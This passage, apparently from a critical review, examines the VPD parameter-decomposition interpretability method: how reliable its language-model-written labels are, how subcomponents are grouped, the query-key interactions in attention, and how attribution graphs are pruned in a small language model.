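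Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than consistency. This is possible, but it would take away part of the method's original appeal. If reruns produce different parts, a label such as "closes brackets" describes a part of one decomposition, and another researcher who reruns the method may not find that part. The scores also don't show that the runs describe the network equally well, because each run could be partly failing in a different way.

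### Evidence from outside the team

VPD's developers ran the main comparison themselves, on one small model. In their forum post, they write that VPD "compares somewhat favourably" with transcoders. As of October 2026, no transcoder researcher seems to have published a direct reply.

The closest thing to an outside comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who treat a transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition. A transcoder entry that passes on its reading *v* · *x* when active, and nothing otherwise, behaves like a rank-one part with an on-off switch. They trained such a transcoder on the same three matrices they had tried VPD on, with the same average number of active parts.

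They then tried to change one feature of the matrix's output by deleting the parts with the strongest estimated effect on it. A good decomposition should allow this without disturbing other features. The deletions were 2.5 to 4.3 times as well targeted as random ones with the transcoder, but only 0.5 to 0.9 times as well targeted as random ones with VPD.

This is a poor result for VPD on a task that parameter decomposition is supposed to make easier, but the earlier cautions about tuning and rival methods apply here too. Cao and colleagues also measured different things from Bushnaq and colleagues, and did not test how much the loss rises at a given sparsity or whether the transcoder's parts still work when the rest of the model changes.

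## How the parts are grouped and labelled

VPD gives each subcomponent a read direction and a write direction, but no description in words. With nearly 10,000 subcomponents alive, Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions. They also developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it.

### Writing the labels

The team ran training text through the model and recorded how often each subcomponent's importance exceeded 0.1. They then randomly sampled up to 30 passages where this happened. Each passage contained the token at which the importance exceeded 0.1 and 20 tokens on either side, or fewer near the ends of a text.

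They also compiled statistics on the tokens associated with each subcomponent, both the token the model is reading and the ones it predicts next. One statistic, pointwise mutual information, compares how common a token is when the subcomponent is important with how common it is in general. If "it" makes up 1 percent of all text but 80 percent of the tokens on which a subcomponent is important, the ratio is 80 and the score is its base-2 logarithm, 6.3. If a word like "the" appears often only because it is common everywhere, its score is close to zero.

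The team gave this evidence to Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with a short description of VPD and the subcomponent's location in the network. The model returned a label of about eight words and a summary of its reasoning. The team labelled the 10,000 subcomponents that were most often active, and considered the rest too rarely active to label reliably.

### Importance and activation

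Gemini saw two numbers for each token on which the subcomponent was important. One was the importance. The other was the subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly the input aligns with the read direction *v*, scaled by the length of the write direction *u*:

‖*u*‖ (*v* · *x*)

In the earlier example of a rank-one matrix, *v* was (1, 0), *u* was (0, 2) and the input was (3, 5), so the activation was 2 × 3 = 6. The activation depends only on the subcomponent and its input, while importance also depends on what the rest of the network does with the result.

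A subcomponent can therefore have a high activation on a word without being important there. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query subcomponent with a high activation on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It is typically important when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is", but not when the verb follows "she" or "they". This is because a query affects the output only if it matches a key earlier in the text, and "she" doesn't provide a matching key.

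Superposition also causes mismatches between activation and importance, because interference between overlapping read directions produces activations that don't matter to the output. The team therefore told Gemini to rely mainly on importance, and to treat high activation with low importance as background. This is sensible, but the importances come from a trained predictor, and the adversarial search showed that the predictor makes mistakes, which can make labels wrong.

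The team also told Gemini how to interpret the sign of the activation. Flipping the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves the rank-one matrix unchanged, so the sign has no meaning when a subcomponent's activations are all negative. But if they are positive on some tokens and negative on others, the subcomponent may have two separate functions.

### Sample labels and known errors

Each subcomponent's name gives its layer, its matrix and a number. These are some of Gemini's labels:

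| Subcomponent | Matrix | Label |
|---|---|---|
| L1.Attn.q:308 | Attention query | fires on existence and state verbs (is, was, there are/is) |
| L1.Attn.k:218 | Attention key | fires on the pronoun 'it' predicting subsequent verbs |
| L1.Attn.v:299 | Attention value | fires on commas and semicolons |
| L1.Attn.v:1014 | Attention value | subordinating conjunctions and relative pronouns |
| L2.MLP.down:1672 | Second MLP matrix | predicts emoticon continuations after colon or equals |
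| L2.MLP.down:3382 | Second MLP matrix | predicts emoticon continuations after colon, semicolon, or equals |

The last two labels are nearly identical, and at least four other subcomponents of the same matrix have labels about emoticons. Gemini labelled each subcomponent separately, so the labels don't reliably show how similar subcomponents differ. *DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem with sparse autoencoders. Two entries may each be active on an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms, with no clear difference between them. Each entry looks fine by itself, so a test that scores one entry at a time misses the problem.

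Bushnaq and colleagues report several wrong or incomplete labels that they noticed while studying particular subcomponents. For example, L1.Attn.q:149 and L1.Attn.q:497 tend to be active on the tokens just after the first token of a text, but their labels leave this out. The evidence the team lists for Gemini doesn't include a token's position, so the only clue to it would have been passages that were cut short at the start.

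L2.MLP.down:773 seems important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things. Its label leaves out the pronouns, even though Gemini had statistics on the predicted tokens.

L0.MLP.down:3473 is harder to label because it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. It is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones. Even a perfect labeller would struggle to cover all this in eight words. The frequency penalty was meant to break up subcomponents like this one, so the difficulty is at least partly due to the decomposition.

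Other cases are less clear. The label for L3.Attn.v:120 links it to formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, but it is sometimes slightly active on nearby words such as "Appendix" and "proof". The team couldn't explain L1.Attn.o:362. It is active throughout short stretches of text that seem to run between delimiters, but they couldn't tell which delimiters.

These examples show how labels can go wrong, but the team doesn't report an error rate. Checking a random sample of a few hundred labels by hand would provide one.

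### Intruder detection

Labelling works only if the passages on which a subcomponent is active have something in common. Cao and colleagues measured this for VPD with intruder detection, which doesn't need labels. A judge sees five texts and tries to pick the one on which the subcomponent isn't active.

The judge is usually a language model, so it matters whether its results agree with people's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took the test themselves on 56 autoencoder entries and were right 65 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the entries in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85), though people mostly scored higher. The agreement is encouraging, but the human judges were the researchers who proposed the test.

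In their own version of the test, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD subcomponents scored about as well as entries from transcoders trained the usual way, and better than entries from end-to-end transcoders. These results ignore importances below 0.1, and VPD scored far worse when the test included them.

The team defends the cut-off by noting that, in the reconstruction results, subcomponents with importances below 0.1 made almost no difference to the loss. But the cut-off also removes the cases where a subcomponent's role is hardest to recognise, so the score covers only the clearer cases.

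Weak activations are a problem for autoencoders too. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy was up to 20 percent higher on an entry's strongest activations than on its weakest. They also ran a test with five texts that all activated the same entry, four strongly and one weakly. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time, which suggests that strong and weak activations often differ in meaning.

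Some of VPD's improvement may therefore be a gain that any method would get by discarding its weak activations. Transcoders already discard some of theirs, because their training limits the number of active entries. Trying several cut-offs for every method would make the comparison fairer.

A high score can also come from surface patterns. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used intruder detection on a protein model and found that a simple rule based on amino acid identity did better than the judge. The judge's accuracy also rose from 28 percent when the intruder was listed first to 40 percent when it was listed last. The order was random, so this bias added noise without favouring particular entries.

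A subcomponent that is active on a single word should easily score well, whatever it does with that word. One that responds to position, like L1.Attn.q:149, may score badly even though its role is quite specific, because the texts it is active on have no subject in common.

### Does a label predict new text?

Even a coherent subcomponent can have a wrong label. Gemini wrote each label after reading up to 30 passages, so it isn't surprising if the label fits them. A harder test is to predict, from the label alone, when the subcomponent will be active in text the labeller never saw.

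*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one version of this test. One language model describes autoencoder entries using one set of articles, and a different model uses those descriptions to predict the entries' activity on another set. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a text that activates the entry higher than a text that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

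Some of the inactive texts are random, and others activate an entry with a similar write direction. These harder texts would be especially useful for VPD, which has many similar labels. The label "Punctuation and symbols" might easily separate a subcomponent's texts from random ones, but not from texts that activate other punctuation subcomponents.

A label may also be broader than what the part responds to. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether parts whose labels refer to a sentence's meaning stay active when the sentence is reworded or translated. It uses Serbian because Serbian has two alphabets, which makes it possible to change the script without changing the words. If a part stops being active when only the alphabet changes, a label that names a topic is too broad.

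Bushnaq and colleagues don't report either kind of test for their labels. The intruder scores can't replace such a test, because the judge never sees the labels.

### Does a label describe what a part does?

A label may predict when a part is active without describing its effect on the output. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual autoencoder entries, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. Few entries had a consistent effect, and entries with clear descriptions sometimes had weak or unexpected effects.

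*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines an entry with the working label "AI self-disclaimer". The label was based on the phrases that activated the entry most strongly, such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". When the researchers added a large amount of the entry, only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and normally varied, compared with 89 of 96 when they left it alone. If the entry only produced disclaimers, adding more of it should change little, and subtracting it should suppress them. A change that large might disrupt the text whichever entry they used, but the result still doesn't support the label as a description of the entry's effect.

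VPD labels should have an advantage here, because Gemini saw passages where removing the subcomponent is supposed to change the output. However, a subcomponent's importance doesn't show what it contributes. The evidence doesn't fully support labels that begin with "predicts", because the statistics on predicted tokens describe the whole model's predictions when the subcomponent is important, and other subcomponents may be responsible for those predictions.

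One could check a label such as "predicts emoticons and smiley faces" by removing the subcomponent and seeing whether emoticons become less likely. Bushnaq and colleagues remove a few subcomponents when they trace single predictions, but they don't test the labels in general. It is therefore safer to read most labels as guesses about when their subcomponents matter.

### Grouping by description length

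In the SPD experiments, researchers had to work out by hand which subcomponents belonged to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an automatic grouping method based on minimum description length, the principle that the best description of data is the shortest one.

What the method tries to shorten is a description of the components that the model uses at each token. A group counts as in use when any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01. The total cost, summed over all groups, is

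Σ *s* (log₂ *k* + *α r*)

where *k* is the number of groups, *s* is the number of tokens on which a group is in use, and *r* is the number of subcomponents in it. The term log₂ *k* is the number of bits needed to pick one group from the list. The term *α r* is the cost of writing out the group's contents, and the researchers choose *α*.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so that naming one takes 13.3 bits. Two subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens, including 50 where both are important. With *α* = 5, keeping them separate gives a total of 200 × (13.3 + 5), or about 3,660. Merging them into one group of two subcomponents, used on 150 tokens, gives a lower total of 150 × (13.3 + 10), or about 3,490. With *α* = 10, merging would raise the total from about 4,660 to about 4,990.

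More generally, let *c* be the share of one subcomponent's tokens on which the other is also important. If the two are equally frequent and there are many groups, merging them lowers the cost when

*α* < *c* / (1 − *c*) × log₂(*k*) / 2

With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that coincide half the time merge if *α* is below about 6.6, and two that coincide 90 percent of the time merge if *α* is below about 60. Two that always coincide merge at any value of *α*.

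A low *α* produces a few large groups. A short list of names is then enough to describe what the model used on each text, which makes it easier to combine explanations of different texts. But each name stands for many weights, some of which the model doesn't need at a given token. At *α* = 0, the optimal solution is one group that contains everything. A high *α* keeps the groups small, so there is less to inspect for any single prediction, but there are more separate parts to relate to one another.

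The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, trying to minimize an objective function. Always making the best available merge could rule out better groupings later, so the procedure picks at random and strongly favours the best merges. The best merge has about an 18 percent chance of being picked, and the best five together have about 63 percent. Once only one group is left, the researchers go back to the point at which further merges stopped lowering the objective function.

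### Why the team rarely used the groups

Some of the resulting groups look reasonable. One joins a value subcomponent in layer 1 with two in layer 2, and all three are important mainly on opening angled brackets. But the team found that most subcomponents made sense individually, so they seldom used the groups and didn't tune *α* carefully. Grouping also did little to make reruns agree.

The merge rule can group unrelated subcomponents that are important on most tokens, because it depends on how often two subcomponents are important together, without correcting for chance. If two unrelated subcomponents are each important on 95 percent of tokens, each will be important on about 95 percent of the tokens where the other is. With 10,000 groups, the rule would merge them for any *α* below about 126. Layer 1 has a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that are each important on more than 96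 percent of tokens. These two do work together, but the rule might have merged them even if they didn't.

The method also compares importances only at the same token, which is a serious limitation for attention. In "it is", a key subcomponent that is important on "it" works with a query subcomponent that is important on "is". Because they are important on different tokens, *c* is close to zero and they stay in separate groups unless *α* is tiny. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore cannot detect circuits that span several positions, so researchers have to use other means to find which subcomponents work together in attention.

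## What the parts show about attention

Bushnaq and colleagues examined the attention calculation, mainly in layer 1 of their 67-million-parameter model, to find out which query and key subcomponents work together across positions.

### Why the head is the wrong unit

Most earlier studies of attention examined one head at a time. Some heads have a recognisable job. An induction head, for example, predicts "Potter" after "Harry" if the full name appeared earlier in the text. Many other heads have no recognisable job. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that failed to interpret more than 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2. It also cites examples of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but take part in unrelated tasks, such as forming acronyms.

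A single behaviour can also be spread across several heads. Each head's attention pattern then shows only part of the behaviour, mixed with whatever else the head does. In a small constructed model described by He and colleagues, two heads share five separate attention operations.

Each attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model has six heads, numbered 0 to 5. A query or key is a list of 768 numbers, and each head uses 128 of them. A query or key subcomponent has one read direction, but its write direction has a separate stretch of 128 numbers for each head. VPD can therefore find parts that act in one head or in all six.

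Layer 1 has 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents that are alive. Most of the query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly consider this only weak evidence that the heads share computations, because a random write direction would also have weight in every head.

### An attention score as a sum over pairs

A head compares the query at one position with the key at another by multiplying their numbers in order and adding up the products. The result is the attention score. VPD writes the query as a sum of contributions from the query subcomponents, and the key as a sum of contributions from the key subcomponents. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair:

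score = Σᵢⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *x*ₜ) (*u*ᵢʰ · *R* *u*ⱼʰ) (*v*ⱼ · *x*ₛ)

Here *i* runs over the query subcomponents and *j* over the key subcomponents. The current position is *t*, the position it may attend to is *s*, and *h* is the head. Each term has three factors:

- *v*ᵢ · *x*ₜ is how strongly the current token's input aligns with the query subcomponent's read direction.
- *u*ᵢʰ · *R* *u*ⱼʰ is how well the two write directions match within head *h*, after an adjustment *R* for the distance between the positions.
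- *v*ⱼ · *x*ₛ is how strongly the other token's input aligns with the key subcomponent's read direction.

With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents alive, each head has 720 such terms. The formula leaves out the small remainder Δ and a constant scaling.

Suppose the two readings are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score. It would add nothing if any of the three factors were zero. The softmax turns scores into shares of attention by taking exponentials, so an extra 3 makes the position's weight about 20 times as large relative to the others.

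The adjustment *R* comes from rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding the distance between tokens. It rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key by an angle that depends on the distance. If two directions in a plane have a match of 1 before rotation, and the rotation is 30 degrees per position, the match falls to 0.87 at a distance of one token, zero at three and −1 at six. A real head has 64 such planes that rotate at different speeds, so the match can vary with distance in more complex ways. The same two subcomponents can therefore increase attention to nearby tokens and decrease attention to distant ones.

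### Two measures of interaction

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures of how strongly a pair interacts. One, the static interaction strength, depends almost entirely on the weights. It is the match between the two write directions at a given distance in a given head, scaled by the lengths of the read directions. The weights alone don't show whether the pair usually raises or lowers the score, because that depends on the signs of the two readings, so the researchers take the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on tokens where it is important.

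The data-dependent interaction strength is the whole term in the formula, including both readings, for two particular tokens. These terms add up to the attention score, so researchers can leave a pair out of the sum and see how the attention pattern changes.

To compare heads, the team rescales the static strengths so that each head has the same average and spread. They argue that the original averages and scales are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax. Adding the same amount to all of a head's scores does leave its attention unchanged, but rescaling them changes it. With two positions to choose from, a lead of 1 in the score splits attention 73 to 27 percent, and a lead of 2 splits it 88 to 12. The rescaled strengths show which pairs stand out within a head, but they can't show that a pair matters equally in two heads.

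### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In layer 1 of this model, that head is head 1, which puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

The subcomponents q:316 and k:329 (short for L1.Attn.q:316 and L1.Attn.k:329) seem responsible for this behaviour. They are the largest query and key subcomponents in the layer and are important most often, on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens respectively. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and other heads. Since both are important almost everywhere, the behaviour depends mainly on distance and hardly at all on the text's content.

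The team tested this by removing query subcomponents from the model and measuring average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this average.

That test alone doesn't isolate the pair, because q:316 also interacts with other keys. In a second test, the team removed only the q:316 and k:329 term from the attention scores on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Together the tests are good evidence that this pair produces the behaviour in several heads at once, although both measure attention and not the model's predictions.

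It is less clear that the heads share one mechanism. VPD's penalty on importance is lower for one subcomponent that serves six heads than for six that serve one each, so VPD tends to combine them if all the heads need the same reading on almost every token, even if each head uses the result for a different purpose. The pair shows that the heads select positions to attend to in a similar way, but not that they use the information from those positions in the same way.

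### Attention to earlier syntax boundaries

The same query subcomponent, q:316, also interacts with the key subcomponent k:119, which is important on 16 percent of tokens. These include brackets, punctuation, line breaks, end-of-text markers and some common words such as "the" and "and". Since q:316 is almost always important, the interaction depends mainly on whether one of these tokens appeared earlier.

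Distance has the opposite effect here. The static interaction between q:316 and k:119 is strongest further back in the text, in almost every head. Bushnaq and colleagues then looked at the attention patterns on a range of prompts and found that the heads seem to cover different distances:

| Head | Attention to boundary tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A few tokens back |
| 1 | Mainly more attention to the current token when it is itself a boundary |
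| 2 | Slight, and only in the very recent past |
| 3 | Unclear; seems limited to certain boundary tokens, usually nearby |
| 4 | Many tokens back |
| 5 | A few tokens back |

These descriptions are based on the static strengths and on example prompts. A pair may add to a position's score without drawing much attention there, because other pairs may add more to the scores of other positions. The team suggests this is one reason some heads attend only to recent boundaries.

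The team reports no ablation of k:119 like the one for q:316. An obvious test would be to remove k:119 and measure attention to punctuation at different distances, which would also show whether head 4 depends on k:119 for its long range.

The model probably uses this behaviour to keep track of a text's structure, such as whether a quotation is open, what kind of list it is continuing and which bracket is still open. This is the team's guess, since they didn't generally follow the information into later layers. The guess about brackets has some support, because k:119 is among the parts the model needed to predict a closing angled bracket in one case.

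### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

The third behaviour depends on the content of both tokens. Its query subcomponent, q:308, has a high activation on linking verbs, which connect a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". As noted earlier, it usually matters only when the verb comes after "it" or "there". It pairs with two key subcomponents, k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" and also to "here" and "it".

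Linguists distinguish several constructions of this kind. In "there is a problem", "there" introduces something that exists. In "it is unlikely that they will come", "it" is a dummy subject that doesn't refer to anything. In "it is mine", "it" refers to a particular thing. k:218 is important for both uses of "it", though it tends to be more important for the dummy subject. The subcomponent therefore detects "it" followed by a linking verb and doesn't separate the two meanings.

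The formula explains why q:308 can respond strongly to a verb and still have little effect on attention. In the earlier example, the query's reading on "is" is 2, the match is 0.5 and the key's reading on "it" is 3, so the pair adds 3 to the score and gives "it" about 20 times as much weight as it would have without the pair. If the subject is "she", the key's reading might be only 0.1. The pair then adds 0.1, which raises the weight by about a tenth. Removing q:308 therefore changes the attention a lot in the first sentence and hardly at all in the second, even though the query's reading on "is" is 2 in both. Similarly, k:485 tends to matter only if a linking verb follows.

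Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the two pairs have overlapping but somewhat specialised roles. In a phrase such as "make it probable", where no linking verb follows "it", k:218 still detects the dummy "it" but k:485 does not. For "there is" and "here are", k:485 contributes most.

The detector also gives false alarms. A linking verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The interaction stays strong at quite long distances, so the pair alone doesn't limit attention to cases where "it" is the verb's subject. The team gives examples but no error rate. They don't know whether layer 1 is too early in the model for a cleaner detector or the model is too small to learn one.

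These interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent from the other four. The weights of q:308 are also concentrated in those two heads. A researcher studying head 3 alone could probably have found much of this behaviour, so it is weaker evidence against treating the head as a unit than attention to the previous token is. It better shows what the decomposition adds within a head, because the decomposition separates this behaviour from everything else head 3 does.

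The evidence for the third behaviour comes from interaction strengths and from reading examples. The importances add some support, since VPD trains them to predict the effects of removal, but the team doesn't report removing q:308 and measuring the result. One could remove it and check whether predictions change more after "it is" than after "she is".

### What information the heads move

A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from those positions. Within one head, the value and output matrices combine into a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 128, so the head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

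To find out what information the heads move with a key, the team looked for value subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens as the key subcomponent. For k:119 there are at least 17, many with labels about punctuation or formatting, including ones for commas and semicolons, for opening brackets and quotation marks, and for line breaks. The heads therefore seem to carry forward what kind of boundary came before, not just that there was one.

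For "it" and "there", the same four value subcomponents most often accompany the keys k:218 and k:485. A fifth, v:448, seems to accompany only k:485. Bushnaq and colleagues think these values carry information about both grammar and content.

Such associations are indirect. The key subcomponent k:329 is important on nearly every token, so it accompanies every value subcomponent. If a value is important on a comma, a later token may have received it because the comma was a boundary or only because the comma was the previous token. Removing one pair at a time and measuring how much of each value still reaches the later token would distinguish these explanations.

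The team also asked whether heads that attend to the same position carry the same information. The heads might carry copies, which would protect against noise, or different information, which would let the layer move more than a single head can. For each pair of heads, the team compared the directions they read from and, separately, the directions they write to. They measured the overlap with a cosine similarity for matrices, which is 1 for complete overlap and 0 for none.

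Unrelated heads also overlap to some extent, because each covers up to 128 of only 768 dimensions. For two random heads the expected similarity is about

128 / (768 + 128 + 1) = 0.143

and a simulation gave the same value. Activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the team gave more weight to directions in which they vary a lot, and simulated a new baseline to match.

For attention to the previous token, the heads' read directions overlapped about as much as those of random heads, or slightly less, and their write directions overlapped about as much, or slightly more. The team describes these effects as very weak and takes them to suggest that the heads read mostly different information, with little redundancy. But overlap this close to the random baseline is what one would expect if training had put no pressure on it, so the result gives little support to the idea that training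 led the heads to divide up the work.

The comparison is also limited because it uses the tokens where k:329 is important, which is nearly all of them. It therefore describes the heads in general and can't isolate the information that moves because of this behaviour. The same comparison for k:119 is more specific, since it uses only 16 percent of tokens. There too, the heads didn't read from very similar directions, but they wrote to somewhat more similar directions than random heads would.

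*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the combined output of an attention layer's heads has low-rank structure, meaning it lies mostly in relatively few directions. Some overlap in what the heads write would fit this result.

The six heads align with some of the same value subcomponents despite their low overall overlap. The team listed the five value subcomponents best aligned with each head on tokens where k:119 is important, and two of them, v:984 and v:346, appear in all six lists. Gemini labelled v:984 as relating to punctuation and symbols, and v:346 as relating to the difference between function words and content words. So the heads may share a few prominent kinds of information and differ in the rest. The corresponding lists of output subcomponents are harder to interpret, and one subcomponent listed for head 2 is labelled as having no clear pattern.

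### Other ways to take attention apart

Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method gives a satisfying decomposition of attention "perhaps for the first time". In its summary, Goodfire makes the stronger claim that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span several heads. A method published a year earlier casts doubt on that claim.

He and colleagues replace each attention layer with a substitute that they call Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and only a few of them are active at a token. They trained these substitutes to match the outputs of the original attention layers in two models:

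| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Lorsa heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 |

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour that the original model spreads over several heads. One such head predicts "you" when the same phrase appeared earlier in the text, and draws almost equally on two heads of Pythia-160M. Training produced these heads automatically. In an automated test of how well descriptions fit, Lorsa heads scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

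Lorsa also gives detailed results on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. For the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found three Lorsa heads that carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for the second number.

VPD has two advantages over Lorsa. VPD's parts belong to the model's own weights, whereas Lorsa is a trained substitute and has the same weakness as a transcoder. VPD also explains more about why a head attends where it does. Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, but its queries and keys have as many dimensions as an original head's, because performance dropped markedly when He and colleagues used fewer. They suggest that a single behaviour may need several dimensions to match queries with keys.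 VPD allows for this by adding up several query-key pairs, as it does with the two keys for "it is" and "there is".

In another approach, Kamath and colleagues (2025) added attention layers to the diagrams of influence that researchers draw with cross-layer transcoders. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this method doesn't split attention into units that can span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues are competitors, but they are describing what the method does, not how well it performs.

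Earlier work on parameter decomposition doesn't settle who was first. Christensen and Smith recovered an induction circuit from a toy model with one head per layer, so their result couldn't show whether their method handles behaviour spread over several heads.

It is therefore more accurate to claim only that VPD may be the first method to find such computations automatically in a language model's own weights. Even then, VPD automatically finds only the subcomponents. The researchers identified the three behaviours by studying plots of interaction strengths and reading examples. No one has yet published a comparison of VPD and Lorsa on the same model, so whether VPD's result is more satisfying is partly a matter of taste.

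### How much of the attention remains unexamined

The three behaviours involve four of the 720 pairs of alive query and key subcomponents in layer 1. These four probably account for more of the attention than that fraction suggests, since two of them include q:316, which is important almost everywhere, and one of those two also includes k:329. The team doesn't report what share of the attention the four pairs explain. Other subcomponents in the layer look interpretable but haven't been studied in comparable depth. They include a key for line breaks and end-of-text markers (k:290) and several subcomponents that matter mainly at the start of a text.

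Layer 1 may also be a poor choice, because it has fewer than half as many alive subcomponents as any other layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found particularly many interactions in layer 1 when they measured how much the subcomponents in each MLP layer interfere with one another. They take this as a further sign that its decomposition may be "somewhat pathological". They measured the MLP, not the attention matrices, so the result doesn't directly undermine the evidence for the three behaviours. A similar analysis of attention in layer 2 or 3 would show whether such clear pairs are typical.

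No one has checked whether a rerun of VPD finds the same pairs. Whole subcomponents match poorly between runs, as the comparison with transcoders showed. The decomposition affects how the total attention score is divided among pairs, though not the total itself. A second run might split q:316 into several subcomponents, or combine k:218 with k:485.

The team says it has "barely scratched the surface" of attention in this small model. They haven't systematically studied how attention parts in one layer work with those in another, although even the simple induction circuit in the toy model needs two layers.

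## Tracing and editing single predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs to trace a prediction from the input tokens to the output. Each point is a subcomponent at one position in a prompt, and each arrow shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on that prompt. They drew graphs for three short prompts, and also rewrote one subcomponent by hand to see whether the model would change as they expected.

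### How strongly one part affects another

The number on an arrow is the product of three factors:

attribution = (∂*a*ₜ / ∂*a*ₛ)* × *a*ₛ × *g*ₛ

Here *s* is the source, *t* is the target, *a* is a subcomponent's reading, *v* · *x*, and *g* is its importance. The gradient gives the change in the target's reading per unit change in the source's reading. Multiplying it by the source's reading estimates the source's whole contribution. The last factor removes sources with low predicted importance on this prompt, even if their readings are high.

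The asterisk means that the gradient covers only direct effects. Suppose a source has a reading of 4 and directly raises the target by 0.5 per unit. It also raises a third subcomponent by 1 per unit, which raises the target by 0.25 per unit. The ordinary gradient is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, for a contribution of 3. Stopping the gradient at the third subcomponent leaves 0.5, for a contribution of 2. The remaining 1 is counted in the arrow from the third subcomponent to the target.

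To get direct effects, the team stops the gradient at every subcomponent except the source. Every layer adds its result to the residual stream, so a subcomponent in layer 0 can directly affect one in layer 3, and looking only at neighbouring layers would miss this. Most arrows connect subcomponents at the same position in the text. The exceptions start at keys and values, which can influence an attention layer's output at a later position.

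### Keeping only what one prediction needs

Even a short prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents, and many of them have nothing to do with the prediction of interest. The team therefore prunes the graph as follows:

1. Run the importance predictor on the prompt and drop every subcomponent with an importance of zero.
2. Give each remaining subcomponent, at each position, an importance that can be adjusted. The subcomponents themselves stay fixed.
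3. Adjust these importances to make the chosen token likely, while penalising every importance above zero.
4. Keep the subcomponents whose importance is still above zero at the end.

During the third step, the model runs with both random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's training. The adversarial search takes four steps and can change only subcomponents that were in use on the prompt before pruning. This restriction is meant to keep the search from exploiting accidental noise, since there are no other texts to constrain it.

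This procedure rewards giving the correct token a high probability, rather than matching the probability that the original model gave it. This difference matters for interpreting the results.

For comparison, the team also prunes without random or adversarial removals, using the importances as the masks, so a dropped subcomponent is always fully off. I'll call this plain pruning.

### "The princess lost her crown"

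After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Adversarial pruning leaves a graph of 150 subcomponents for this prediction. The two strongest positive influences on "her" follow different paths.

One route carries the information that the princess is female. Two subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP, including the polysemantic L0.MLP.down:3473, detect it at the word "princess". A value subcomponent in layer 3 reads the result, and attention moves it forward to "lost", where the output subcomponent L3.Attn.o:281 raises the score of "her". The key subcomponent in this route is important on almost every token, so the model probably attends to "princess" because it is the previous word, not because it is a gendered noun.

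When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only L3.Attn.o:281 from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his". This supports the route without relying on the pruning.

The other route starts at "lost". Verb-related subcomponents in layer 0 feed L2.MLP.up:401, which seems to detect words used as verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", the first "like" has a reading of 19.1 and an importance of 1, while the second has a reading of 2.9 and an importance of 0. This subcomponent feeds L2.MLP.down:773, which raises the score of "her".

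"Expects a pronoun" is probably a safer description of this second route than the team's, which specifies an object pronoun. "Her" is a possessive in this sentence, and the same route appears in the graph for "The prince lost his crown".

The two routes account for only a small part of the graph. The team doesn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

### Six parts that are enough

Plain pruning gives a much smaller graph. It has six subcomponents, which almost exactly match the most strongly attributed ones on the two routes. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun when the model runs with each graph's importances, under three kinds of mask:

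| Prediction and pruning | Subcomponents | Original model | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", adversarial | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", plain | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
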